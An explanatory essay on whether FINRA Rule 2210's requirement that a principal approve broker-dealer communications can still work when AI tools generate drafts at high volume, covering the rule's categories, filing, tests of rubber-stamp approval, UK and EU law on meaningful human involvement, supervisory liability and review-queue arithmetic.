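# Whether principal pre-approval of communications survives AI-generated volume

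## The rule: which communications a principal must approve

A broker-dealer is a firm that buys and sells securities, such as stocks, bonds and fund shares, for its customers (as a broker) or for its own account (as a dealer). Most US broker-dealers that do business with the public belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, not-for-profit body that writes rules for its member firms, examines the firms and disciplines those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, oversees FINRA and reviews its rule changes. Inside each firm, registered representatives deal with customers, and principals supervise the representatives. A principal is a person registered with FINRA as qualified to supervise part of the firm's business.

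FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210) requires a principal to approve most written material for ordinary investors before the firm uses it. This includes advertisements, brochures, web pages and form letters.

The rule requires approval by an "appropriately qualified" principal, and FINRA gives an example in its FAQ on the rule. A principal with a Series 26 registration, which covers mutual funds and variable insurance contracts, may not approve a retail communication about a business development company, because such a company is not registered as an investment company. That communication needs a principal with a broader registration, such as the Series 24 for general securities principals. A firm with several principals may therefore have only one or two who can approve a particular communication.

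### Three categories and one set of standards

Rule 2210 divides written communications, including electronic ones, by who receives them. A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail investors within any period of 30 calendar days, while correspondence goes to 25 or fewer. An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, which include government bodies, retirement plans with at least 100 participants, and other FINRA member firms and their registered staff. Everyone else is a retail investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm.

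Whether a message counts as correspondence or a retail communication depends only on how many customers receive it. A paragraph that a representative sends to 25 customers is correspondence, but it becomes a retail communication if it goes to a 26th within the month. The institutional category is less clear-cut, because a firm may not use it if it has reason to believe that the material will reach retail investors. In December 2025, FINRA added that a recipient's ability to forward an e-mail is not by itself such a reason.

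The content standards depend much less on a communication's category, and the general ones cover all three. A communication must be fair and balanced and give the reader a sound basis for evaluating the facts. It may not omit a material fact if the omission would mislead, and it may not contain false, exaggerated or promissory claims. The firm must also consider the audience and explain things accordingly. More specific provisions also apply to some content. For instance, a retail communication that compares two investments must disclose every material difference between them, and one that recommends a security must have a reasonable basis for the recommendation and disclose certain conflicts of interest, such as the firm's making a market in that security.

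A principal can check some of this from the page alone, such as whether the firm's name is missing. The principal has to look elsewhere to find out whether a recommendation has a reasonable basis or whether the firm makes a market in the stock.

The best-known specific standard bans predicting or projecting performance. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reported that the SEC had approved a fourth exception to it in October 2026. The exception will let firms present projected performance or targeted returns if they have policies to ensure that the material suits its intended audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of where the figures came from. FINRA does not intend it for mass advertising. The other content standards are unchanged, but for this kind of claim a reviewer will have to know who will receive the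 text as well as what it contains.

### The duty to approve, and its exceptions

By default, a principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department, whichever comes first. The firm must also keep a copy and record the dates of first and last use, the principal's name and the date of approval.

Rule 2210 lifts the duty for three kinds of retail communication:

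- posts on an "online interactive electronic forum";
- communications that make no "financial or investment recommendation" and do not "otherwise promote a product or service of the member", the member being the firm;
- certain market commentary and similar material that FINRA leaves out of its definition of a research report, unless it makes a recommendation.

These are alternatives, so a post on an interactive forum needs no prior approval even if it promotes a fund, and a brochure that promotes nothing needs none even though it is printed. In each case the firm must still supervise the item as it supervises correspondence, and the content standards still apply. A separate exception covers material that another firm has filed with FINRA and that FINRA has found apparently consistent with the standards, provided that the firm using it does not materially alter it. FINRA can also grant individual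 exemptions for good cause.

FINRA reads the exception for non-promotional material broadly enough to include general market commentary, discussion of economic news, and plain factual explanations of retirement accounts. But a firm can easily lose the exception. A notice telling members of a workplace retirement plan which investment options are changing is ordinarily non-promotional, but it generally becomes promotional if the firm adds a headline or graphic that promotes the new options.

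The forum exception depends on whether content is static or interactive. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes static content as material that typically stays up for the longer term, and interactive content as real-time dialogue with other people. In one of FINRA's worked answers, a representative is holding an online meeting with more than 25 retail investors. If the representative uses the chat feature to post a file promoting a new mutual fund, a principal must have approved the file beforehand. If the representative answers a live question by drawing a diagram of how a bond differs from a stock, no prior approval is necessary, because the drawing was created during the interactive session. Social media posts are harder to classify because only the author can change the text, which makes a post look static, but readers can comment on it and share it at once, which makes it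 look interactive. FINRA now concedes that firms find the distinction difficult to apply.

### Supervision without prior approval

For correspondence, Rule 2210 defers to FINRA's general rule on supervision, *3110. Supervision* (Rule 3110), which requires every firm to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. The firm describes this system in its written supervisory procedures, which should name the individuals responsible for each review, according to FINRA's overview page, *Supervision*.

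Those procedures must provide for a principal's review of incoming and outgoing correspondence to identify complaints, customer instructions, movements of money and securities, and any subject that other rules specifically require to be reviewed. The firm decides how much other correspondence to review, using risk-based principles. It need not read every e-mail before it is sent, but if it doesn't, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that they comply.

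Rule 3110 sets fairly demanding requirements for the reviews that do take place. The record must identify the reviewer, the item, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. The supplementary material states: "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A principal may delegate parts of the work to unregistered people but remains responsible for it. Rule 2210 specifies who must approve a retail communication and when, and requires a record of both, but it has no comparable sentence about what the principal must do before approving one.

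Rule 2210 itself sets similar requirements for institutional communications. The firm must write procedures, suited to its business and customers, for a principal to review them. If the procedures do not require review of every communication before first use, the same training, documentation and follow-up requirements apply.

### Filing with FINRA

Approval happens inside the firm, while filing sends the communication to FINRA, whose staff review it and reply with a letter. Many retail communications are never filed, because the filing requirements cover only certain firms and products.

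For its first year, a new member firm must file its widely disseminated retail communications with FINRA at least 10 business days before first use. Any firm must also file in advance if it advertises a registered fund using a performance ranking or comparison devised by the fund or a party connected to it, or, with narrow exceptions, if its communication concerns security futures (contracts to buy or sell a security at a later date). It cannot use material in these two categories until it has made any changes FINRA specifies. Firms have until 10 business days after first use to file a wider range of material, including promotions of particular mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and variable insurance products, and retail communications about public direct participation programs and registered structured products. FINRA can also demand material in spot checks, and can order a firm that has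 departed from the standards to file in advance.

These filing requirements don't apply to correspondence, institutional communications, forum posts, non-promotional items, or anything the firm has filed before and reuses without material change.

Whatever the filing route, a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA, so review by FINRA's staff never replaces the firm's own. This applies even to communications that would not otherwise need approval. For example, a principal must approve an institutional research report before the firm voluntarily files it.

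From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 4,501 retail communications that its rules required firms to file before first use, and 172,898 that firms could file afterwards. The filings came from 593 firms, with a median of eight per firm. Communications in the second group could reach investors before anyone outside the firm had read them, so the principal is the main check before publication.

### How e-mail and social media loosened the duty

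The duty is older than FINRA, which took over from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 2007. The earliest amendment listed under Rule 2210 took effect in November 1980, and the oldest related notice dates from 1974. The superseded NASD version of FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* included the categories "advertisement" and "sales literature", terms from a time when a firm's public statements were mostly printed pieces. By the time that version was replaced, its definition of an advertisement had expanded to cover websites as well as billboards and telephone directories.

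Online conversation did not fit that model, so the NASD treated it as a kind of speech. Taking part in an interactive electronic forum counted as a public appearance, like speaking at a seminar, and principals did not have to approve public appearances in advance. FINRA's own version of the rule, which took effect on February 4, 2013, moved forum posts into the retail category but exempted them from prior approval and filing. FINRA confirms in its answers that this change did not alter firms' obligations. Unscripted talks still do not need prior approval, but the speaker must observe the general content standards and the firm must supervise. Scripts and slides are written communications and follow the ordinary rules.

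An e-mail to one customer is correspondence, even if it is promotional, so the firm can supervise it based on risk without requiring a principal to approve it first. FINRA's guidance on reviewing electronic communications, Regulatory Notice 07-59, dates from 2007. The current Rule 3110, with its risk-based treatment of correspondence, replaced the NASD's supervision rule on December 1, 2014, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014).

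FINRA addressed social media in two further notices, Regulatory Notice 10-06 (January 2010), which covered blogs and social networking sites, and Regulatory Notice 17-18 (April 2017). Together they set out the distinction between static and interactive content and a test that makes a firm responsible for third-party content it has adopted or become entangled with. FINRA applies the test to presentations by outsiders. A firm has adopted such a presentation about securities if it lets its representatives direct investors to it, and is entangled with it if the firm paid for it or helped arrange it.

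Each of these steps relaxed the duty for communications that resembled conversation. Prepared promotional material for a wide audience stayed under it throughout.

### Text that a machine writes

FINRA has made no exception for artificial intelligence. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (June 2024), it reminded firms that its rules are meant to be technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool, whether the firm built it, bought it, or found it embedded in a product it already used. The notice neither added nor removed requirements. Firms should evaluate such tools before deploying them. A firm that uses one for supervision, such as reviewing electronic correspondence, should have procedures covering the model's accuracy and reliability, data integrity, and model risk management.

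FINRA had posted two answers that deal directly with communications a month earlier, on May 10, 2024. In one, it says that a firm is responsible for everything it sends out, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and that the content standards and the duties to supervise and keep records apply in full. In the other, it says that chatbot messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and number of recipients, and that the firm must supervise them accordingly.

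Under the first answer, a firm cannot excuse a misleading sentence because software wrote it. The second leaves much of the work of classifying communications to the firm. A chatbot's reply to one customer's question looks like correspondence, while a stock answer the same chatbot gives thousands of people looks like a retail communication. FINRA's answer does not cover how to classify replies that fall between the two, or whether a chatbot window might be an interactive forum.

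### One market note, 400 clients

Suppose a representative has 400 retail clients and an AI tool that drafts a weekly market note. The table shows what Rule 2210 requires for different audiences, content and channels.

| What goes out | Category | Prior approval by a principal? |
|---|---|---|
| One text describing last week's market, e-mailed to all 400 clients | Retail communication | No, because it neither recommends nor promotes |
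| The same text with a suggestion to buy a named mutual fund, e-mailed to all 400 | Retail communication | Yes, and the firm must file it within 10 business days of first use |
| The text with the suggestion, e-mailed to 20 clients | Correspondence | No, unless the firm's own procedures require it |
| The text with the suggestion, on the firm's public web page | Retail communication | Yes, and the same filing duty applies |
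| The text with the suggestion, as a reply in a live online discussion | Retail communication on an interactive forum | No |
| The text with the suggestion, e-mailed only to institutional investors | Institutional communication | Only if the firm's own procedures require it |

The suggestion to buy the fund also brings in the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which applies when a firm recommends a security to a retail customer. FINRA notes that the regulation also applies when the firm uses AI to make the recommendation. It applies whether the note is correspondence or a retail communication.

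A later mailing can change the result in the third row, because the 30-day count adds mailings together. If the representative sends the note to 20 clients on June 1 and to 10 others on June 20, then 30 retail investors have received it within 30 days. Read literally, the definition makes the note a retail communication, and the first 20 copies went out without the approval it needed. This will seldom happen to a person who writes a few letters a week, but it might happen often with a tool that reuses its own paragraphs, and the firm would have to track the reuse to know.

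The tool could instead write a separate version for each client, with the fund suggestion in it. If each version counts as its own communication, it has only one recipient, so the firm has sent 400 pieces of correspondence and no principal need approve any of them in advance. If the versions together count as one communication, it went to 400 people and needs approval. It is then unclear whether the principal can approve a representative version or must read all 400, since the duty applies to "each retail communication".

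Rule 2210 contains no test for choosing between these readings. The definition's wording favors the first, since it counts the people who receive a communication and no two clients received the same text. Taken strictly, though, this reading would let a firm escape the duty by changing the salutation. It would also relax supervision where one mistake can spread furthest. If the tool's instructions omit the fund's main risk, all 400 versions may omit it.

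The closest thing to a test is in the filing provisions, which depend on whether a change is material. FINRA does not regard a new color scheme or a layout that adapts to the reader's phone as a material change. A firm may also reuse a filed template with updated statistics and new non-predictive descriptions of market events. FINRA extends this to fact sheets for a fund's different share classes, which are in use at the same time and differ only in their charges and performance. By analogy, 400 notes that differ only in the client's name and portfolio figures are plausibly one communication. Notes that give different reasons for buying the fund, or suggest different funds to different clients, go well beyond what the template provision allows. But this guidance covers only when a firm must file again with FINRA. It does not settle how to count recipients or what a principal must approve,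 and most of what an AI tool would vary between clients is more than a changed figure but less than a changed recommendation.

Firms have told FINRA that the approval duty is hard to apply to AI-generated material because the applicable standard depends on how widely an item is distributed and whether it recommends or promotes anything. FINRA adds that the potential speed and volume of such material make the duty even harder to apply. In July 2026, it proposed to end the blanket duty and let each firm determine, through written risk-based procedures, which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use.

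## What makes an approval meaningful, and who answers for it

A principal who reviews a fund brochure before approving it can correct the draft or stop a bad brochure before an investor relies on it. The employee who writes it may take more care, knowing that someone will check it. The principal's signature also identifies a person who answers for the brochure, and records who allowed it and when. A firm that stops pre-approving some of its communications, as FINRA's proposal would permit, has to get these benefits some other way or go without them.

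### Which jobs need a reader

To stop a bad item, the principal must see it before the firm uses it, recognize what is wrong and have the power to refuse it. To correct it, the principal must also know how to fix it and have time to send it back.

A principal can deter exaggeration while reading less. If a drafter would gain G by getting an exaggerated claim past the principal, would lose C if caught, and is caught with probability p, the drafter is better off leaving the claim out when pC is greater than (1 − p)G. A principal who catches only one such claim in five therefore still deters a drafter who would lose more than four times as much by being caught as the claim would gain. This applies to deliberate exaggeration more than to honest mistakes. It also applies to the people who write a language model's instructions and send its output, though not to the model itself, which has no job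 or bonus to lose.

A firm can name an approver and keep a record without anyone reading the communication. Software can attach a principal's name and the date to a thousand items in a moment, and the record will look much the same as if the principal had read them all. FINRA accepts that some sign-offs achieve little. On the day it published its proposal on Rule 2210, it also proposed to end principals' approval of late allocations of investment advisers' bulk orders, citing "limited utility".

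Approval is a decision to permit use, and it is distinct from authorship. Rule 3110 generally bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, and a principal who writes an AI tool's instructions and then approves its output comes close to doing so. Review means examining an item, perhaps without the authority to block it. Surveillance means checking many communications, usually after they have gone out, for problems or signs that staff are ignoring the firm's procedures. Filing brings in FINRA's staff, but often too late to prevent use. When filing after first use is allowed, the firm has up to 10 business days to file, and in 2025 the staff took another 15 on average to review the item. A misleading fund advertisement could therefore run for about five weeks before FINRA's letter arrived.

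A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so FINRA's review of filings is also an outside check on principals. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA found that 10% of items filed after first use were non-compliant, as were 24% of items filed beforehand and 69% of filings by firms in their first year of membership. FINRA's reviewers therefore often find faults in items that principals have approved. The figures don't measure how many faults principals caught, because the drafts they rejected never reached FINRA, and they cover only the firms and products subject to the filing rules.

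### Telling a rubber stamp from a real approval

Rubber-stamping is approval that depends little or not at all on what the approved item says. The test is whether the principal would have decided differently if the content had been non-compliant. Nobody can rerun a single decision to find out, but a firm can estimate the answer over many decisions by comparing two probabilities. Approval carries information about compliance only if

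P(approve | compliant) > P(approve | non-compliant).

How much an approval should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio between the chance that the principal approves a compliant draft and the chance that the principal approves a non-compliant one. If 10% of drafts are non-compliant, the odds that a given draft is compliant are 9 to 1 before approval. If the principal approves 95% of compliant drafts and 40% of non-compliant ones, approval multiplies those odds by 95/40, to about 21 to 1, and only about 4.5% of approved drafts are non-compliant. If the principal approves 95% of both, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

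The overall approval rate is an average of the two probabilities, weighted by the base rate, so neither can be calculated from it alone. The three reviewers in the table each approve 99% of what they receive.

| Reviewer | Base rate of non-compliance | Compliant drafts approved | Non-compliant drafts approved | Non-compliant share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
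| Rejects one draft in 100 at random | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Catches one fault in ten | 10% | 100% | 90% | About 9% |

Someone who knows the base rate of faulty drafts can put an upper limit on the share the reviewer caught. If 10% of drafts are faulty and the reviewer rejects 1% of all drafts, the reviewer caught at most one in ten of the faulty ones. In general, reviewer sensitivity cannot exceed (1 − A)/q, where A is the approval rate and q is the base rate. A 99% approval rate is therefore reassuring if nearly all the drafts are good, but alarming if many are faulty.

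The approval rate has to count only the principal's first decision on each draft. Otherwise, a principal who sends half the drafts back and approves them once corrected will have a rate near 100%, even though they are clearly reading the drafts.

The two probabilities can also differ when the principal reads nothing. Suppose a principal approves everything from a careful representative and rejects everything from a careless one. Compliant drafts will then be more likely to be approved than faulty ones, but each approval gives information only about the drafter, not about the particular item. If the careful representative writes a faulty draft, it will still be approved.

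### Planting faulty drafts

A firm can measure the gap directly by putting drafts with known faults in the principal's queue. A compliance officer would copy a set of compliant drafts and introduce one fault into each copy, for example by deleting the fund's main risk or adding a promise of returns. The officer would then toss a coin to decide which version of each draft goes into the queue. The principal wouldn't know which drafts were tests, and the firm's system would block them from release whatever the principal decided.

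Suppose a principal reviews 60 clean and 60 faulty versions, and approves 57 of the clean ones and 24 of the faulty ones. The approval rates are 95% and 40%, a gap of 55 percentage points, and the principal's sensitivity to these faults is 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 41 to 69 points. Smaller tests are much less informative, since a principal who catches all ten planted faults could still have a true miss rate of about one in four.

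The coin toss makes the fault independent of everything else about the draft. If the careful representative's name is on half the faulty versions, trust in that representative can't cause the gap. The firm should also report results by type of fault, because a principal may catch nearly every missing disclosure and almost no unsupported recommendations, and a single average would hide this.

Airport security services use a similar method, in which software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Faults in communications are harder to define than weapons, because two qualified principals may disagree over whether a paragraph is balanced. Planted faults therefore have to be clear, which probably makes them easier to catch than real ones. Principals who know that their firm runs such tests may also read more closely, which benefits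 investors but means the results only describe how principals read when they know they may be tested.

FINRA's proposal would require firms that do not review every retail communication before use to conduct surveillance and follow-up, and to keep evidence that they carried out their procedures. A log of approvals shows that a principal approved the items, but only something like a planted-fault test, which checks whether the principal catches deliberately inserted faults, would show that the approvals depended on the items' content.

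### Four hard cases

A principal approves a template once, and software fills it in thousands of times. The approval can be real for the fixed text, since the principal would presumably have rejected a template that omitted the fund's charges. It isn't real for what goes into the blanks, because the principal made the decision before that content existed. This does little harm if the blanks hold a name and an account balance. But if a language model writes a paragraph of reasons into one of them, nobody has approved the part most likely to mislead. Testing the template or model might make up for this, but it would not mean that anyone had approved the message.

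A principal can approve a batch of 200 items with one click, whether or not they have read them all. If they read ten and one of the 200 is faulty, there is a 5% chance that they read the faulty one. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that their decision on that item would have been the same whatever it contained. The software's layout also matters. If it only lets the principal approve or reject the whole batch, they have to hold up 199 other items to stop one doubtful sentence.

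When a principal reads only an AI reviewer's summary of each item, the approval depends on the item's content only through that summary. If the summaries include 80% of faults and the principal acts on 90% of those, together they catch 72%. Even a principal who acted on every fault in the summaries would catch only 80%. This kind of approval may be better than a tired reader's, but nearly all of its ability to separate faulty items from sound ones comes from the software. To measure what the principal contributes, the firm would have to plant items with wrong summaries, and a principal who never opens the originals would miss all of them.

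The last case is a careful reader with no power to refuse. This principal notices every fault, objects, and approves anyway because the sales department has already booked the campaign. Both probabilities are 100%, so the approval is as meaningless as one from somebody who never opened the file. The objections may still lead to corrections, and may later help an investigator. But the problem is how the firm is organized, so training the principal to read better would not fix it.

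### Legal tests of human involvement

Data protection law has faced a very similar problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization could try to avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every result, so regulators had to say what sort of involvement counts. Regulators and courts have worked out their tests in some detail, which makes them useful here, although these laws concern decisions about people, such as refusing a loan. The laws would seldom cover a marketing e-mail, and they do not govern a US broker's approval of one.

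In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarized European and British guidance that reviewers must weigh up a system's recommendation, not routinely apply it, and must have the authority and competence to go against it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), an organization should monitor whether its reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. If so, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. A 99% approval rate can sensibly be treated the same way, as a reason to require other evidence of review from the organization. The ICO added that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding the system, which matters for a principal reviewing a campaign that the sales department has already booked.

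The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay loans, and banks used the scores when deciding whether to lend. Although the bank made the formal decision, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court therefore treated the score itself as the automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if a principal follows an AI reviewer's summary almost every time, the AI reviewer has in effect made the decision. The analogy is imperfect because an attentive principal would also agree almost every time with a very accurate AI reviewer. Like an approval rate, an agreement rate can't show whether the principal is reviewing attentively or just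 deferring to the AI.

The UK has since written the idea into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provision has been fully in force since February 5, 2026, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The same act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human being to accept, reject or influence it. A principal who approves 200 unread items with one click could meet this weaker test, because they had the opportunity to reject each one.

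The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains the stronger test. The reviewer should be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations and risks, and take account of the relevant data. The review must happen before the organization applies the decision, while it can still affect the outcome, and the reviewer should meet these criteria every time. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision. Under these criteria, someone who only approves a template, or who reads a sample of messages after they have gone out, has had no meaningful involvement in the individual messages.

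*Meaningful human involvement* also applies the ICO's test to recruitment software that marks candidates red, amber or green. In its example, a hiring manager reads the green applications and perhaps some amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. A principal with an AI reviewer would probably do the reverse, reading the items the software flags and rubber-stamping the rest, which would then go out to investors.

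An organization that fails the UK test can usually continue lawfully if it gives people safeguards, including information about the decision, a chance to contest it, and reconsideration by a human. The regulator's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this later "human intervention" from "human involvement". FINRA's proposal would similarly let a firm either approve an item in advance or rely on training, surveillance and follow-up. But the UK safeguards depend on the affected person knowing about the decision and having reason to object. An investor who receives a misleading note may not discover the problem until the investment loses money, if ever.

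Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly regulates how systems are designed. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A system could meet all these requirements even if the person using it approved everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the article for concentrating on providers, because the bias also depends on the design and the setting in which people work. The article comes closest to requiring a real second look in its rule for remote biometric identification, which says that, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

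Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

None of these laws includes a test of whether a reviewer's decisions depend on the content. The ICO's criteria cover the authority, competence, information and timing a reviewer needs to make a difference, but a reviewer can meet all of them and still miss most faults. The criteria and the planted-fault test work best together because the criteria can explain a poor result and the test can show whether good conditions were enough.

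### When a principal is personally liable

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC sanction firms and individuals that have "failed reasonably to supervise" someone under their supervision who violated the securities laws. For individuals, the sanctions range from censure to a bar from the industry.

The act also gives supervisors a defense. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must have reasonably carried out their duties under those procedures, with no reasonable cause to believe the procedures were not being followed.

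The defense does not require the supervisor to have read every item. Suppose two principals each miss a misleading note. The first approved 300 drafts in an afternoon, though the firm's procedures required a full reading of each. That principal did not carry out the assigned duty and will struggle to use the defense. The second works at a firm whose procedures require reading all fund recommendations and a tenth of everything else, and did so. That principal has a good chance if the procedures were reasonable. A firm whose procedures require more reading than its principals can do therefore exposes them to liability. If AI reviewers can cheaply screen every draft, that may also change what is "practicable", and a firm that screens none might find its procedures harder to defend.

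The statute covers failure to supervise "another person", and an AI tool is not a person. If a tool invents a performance figure, the supervisor's liability under the statute depends on whether someone they supervised, such as the representative who sent the note, committed a violation. The statute also doesn't cover breaches of FINRA's own rules. FINRA can fill much of this gap with Rule 3110, under which inadequate supervision is a breach even if no one has committed an underlying violation.

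Regulators generally charge a principal personally over a misleading communication only if the principal had supervisory responsibility and failed to exercise it reasonably, for example by ignoring warning signs. The SEC's 1992 report on Salomon Brothers is the standard reference. Senior executives there learned that a trader had submitted a false bid in a Treasury auction, and for months they did little about it. The SEC sanctioned three of them for failure to supervise. It did not charge the firm's chief legal officer, but in discussing his role it explained that being a supervisor depends on having the responsibility, ability or authority to affect the employee's conduct. In 2022, FINRA similarly said that chief compliance officers are liable under Rule 3110 only if their firm has given them supervisory duties.

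Under Rule 2210, it is usually easy to establish who is responsible for a communication, because the firm's record names the principal who approved it. It is harder to establish whether that principal was able to affect what went out. A principal who cannot realistically refuse a draft, or does not have time to read it, is formally responsible for it but has little influence over it.

### Blame without control

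Elish (2019) names this situation in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the system's reputation at the person's expense. Elish developed the idea from high-profile accidents and their media coverage, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In these cases, public attention focused more on the operators and pilots than on the design of the systems they used.

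A principal with a thousand AI drafts a day could end up in the same position. The firm gains speed, the record shows a human approval for each item, and when one turns out to be misleading, the named approver had only a few seconds to review it. Unlike a pilot in an emergency, though, a principal can put off a decision by leaving a draft in the queue. The firm also remains liable alongside the principal, and the statutory defense protects a supervisor who reasonably followed reasonable procedures. Elish's cases show how misplaced blame arises, but they can't show how often it falls on principals. The description fits best where a firm sets approval targets that count against a principal who refuses or delays drafts.

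Defenders of individual approval can reply that holding a named person responsible is a deterrent even when that person reads imperfectly. A principal whose registration is at stake has reason to question doubtful claims, demand better drafts and ask for more staff. The drafter knows who must answer for the text and may be reluctant to cause trouble for a colleague. A modest chance of discovery can be enough to deter if the consequences are serious, as with the exaggerated claim that a principal catches one time in five.

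This is a good argument for keeping a name attached to communications, but how strong it is depends on what the named person can do. If a principal misses a fixed share of faults, a hundred times as many drafts means a hundred times as many missed faults, and the personal risk grows accordingly. That risk gives the principal a strong reason to limit the volume, change the tool's instructions or switch it off, if they have the power to do so. A principal who can only approve faster has no useful response except to resign or to demand so many standard warnings that readers stop noticing them. In that case stiffer penalties for the principal would not help, and the deterrent would work better on whoever decides how many drafts the tool produces.

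The proposal leaves some doubt about who that should be. Firms would have to consider, among other factors, the qualifications of a communication's preparer, and for AI-generated material FINRA suggests that they may look at the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. The International Council for Derivative Trading, which supports the change, asks FINRA in its *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* to confirm that the factor applies to the "reviewer of record". These may be different people. An engineer who validates the tool can fix a fault that affects every message but may not know what makes a fund description misleading, while a principal may recognize the misleading description but have no access to the tool. Unless one person has both the knowledge and the access, a firm that wants its named individuals to have real control would have to name both people and give the principal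 authority to make the engineer act.

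## Volume against reading time

Whether a principal has time to read a draft is a matter of arithmetic. If λ drafts arrive each day and each needs s minutes of review, the day's work is λs minutes. If the firm's reviewers have H minutes between them, the load on the queue is

ρ = λs / H.

When ρ is above 1, the backlog grows by λ − H/s drafts every day.

A principal who has 360 minutes a day for review and needs 12 minutes per item can approve 30 items a day. If the firm adopts an AI tool and its output rises to 3,000 drafts a day, reviewing them at that pace would take 36,000 minutes, which is a full day's work for 100 principals. A single principal would have 7.2 seconds per item. These figures are illustrative, but a firm with 600 representatives would reach this volume if each produced five promotional posts or mailings a day.

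| Drafts per day | Principals needed at 12 minutes each | Time per draft with one principal | One principal's backlog after 20 days at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 12 minutes | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6 minutes | 600 |
| 300 | 10 | 72 seconds | 5,400 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 7.2 seconds | 59,400 |

A principal reading 240 words a minute, a common estimate for adults, gets through about 29 words in 7.2 seconds. A 300-word e-mail takes 75 seconds to read once, so reading all 3,000 drafts without checking anything would take more than ten principals. A principal spends the rest of the 12 minutes on work such as checking whether a recommendation has a reasonable basis.

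Delays also grow before a reviewer reaches full capacity. In the standard model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average wait before review is sρ/(1 − ρ), where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 27 drafts a day, the principal in the example is busy 90% of the time and a draft waits 108 minutes on average. With 29 drafts a day, it waits 348 minutes, almost a full working day. A firm that wants prompt approvals therefore needs spare review capacity.

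### How an overload ends

An overloaded firm can let drafts wait, add reviewers, produce fewer drafts, or spend less time on each.

Waiting works for a temporary surge. But at 3,000 drafts a day, one principal would need 100 working days to clear the first day's drafts alone. A weekly market note would be out of date long before its turn came. Representatives would abandon drafts or stop submitting them, so a long enough delay would reduce the number of communications produced.

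Adding reviewers preserves the 12 minutes, but the firm has to find people with the right registrations and pay them. The best recent evidence on compliance staffing concerns investment advisers, which Rule 2210 does not cover. The Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026) covered 411 firms, 45% of which had two to five compliance staff. Aaron Pinnick of ACA Group, which helped run the survey, said that staffing and budgets had been broadly flat for five or six years, according to A-Team Insight's *AI Expands Buy-Side Compliance Remit as Resources Remain Flat*. ACA sells compliance services, so it has an interest in describing compliance departments as under-resourced. Even so, few firms with two to five compliance staff could move from one reviewer to 100.

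Of the four, spending less time per item can most easily happen without anyone deciding on it. Sales staff complain about delays, new principals appear in the budget, and representatives notice a limit on drafts, but the approval record would look the same whether the review took 12 minutes or 7.2 seconds. Some of the time saving can be legitimate, for instance if software finds the relevant disclosures for the principal. Even if the software halved the review time, the firm would still need 50 principals.

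### A real queue: FINRA's review desk

FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department has its own queue. The table shows its review times in business days, as published in FINRA's July 2026 notice. The last row is a rough estimate of the average number of items in the queue, based on Little's law (arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item stays). It assumes 250 business days a year and uses the average time for items filed after first use, which make up about 97% of the total. The annual counts of required filings come from FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026).

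| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before use: average | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| Filed before use: median | 34 | 24 | 13 |
| Filed before use: slowest quarter took at least | 66 | 43 | 22 |
| Filed after use: average | 38 | 25 | 15 |
| Filed after use: median | 38 | 20 | 14 |
| Required filings received | 55,475 | 62,627 | 60,006 |
| Estimated filings awaiting a reply | 8,400 | 6,300 | 3,600 |

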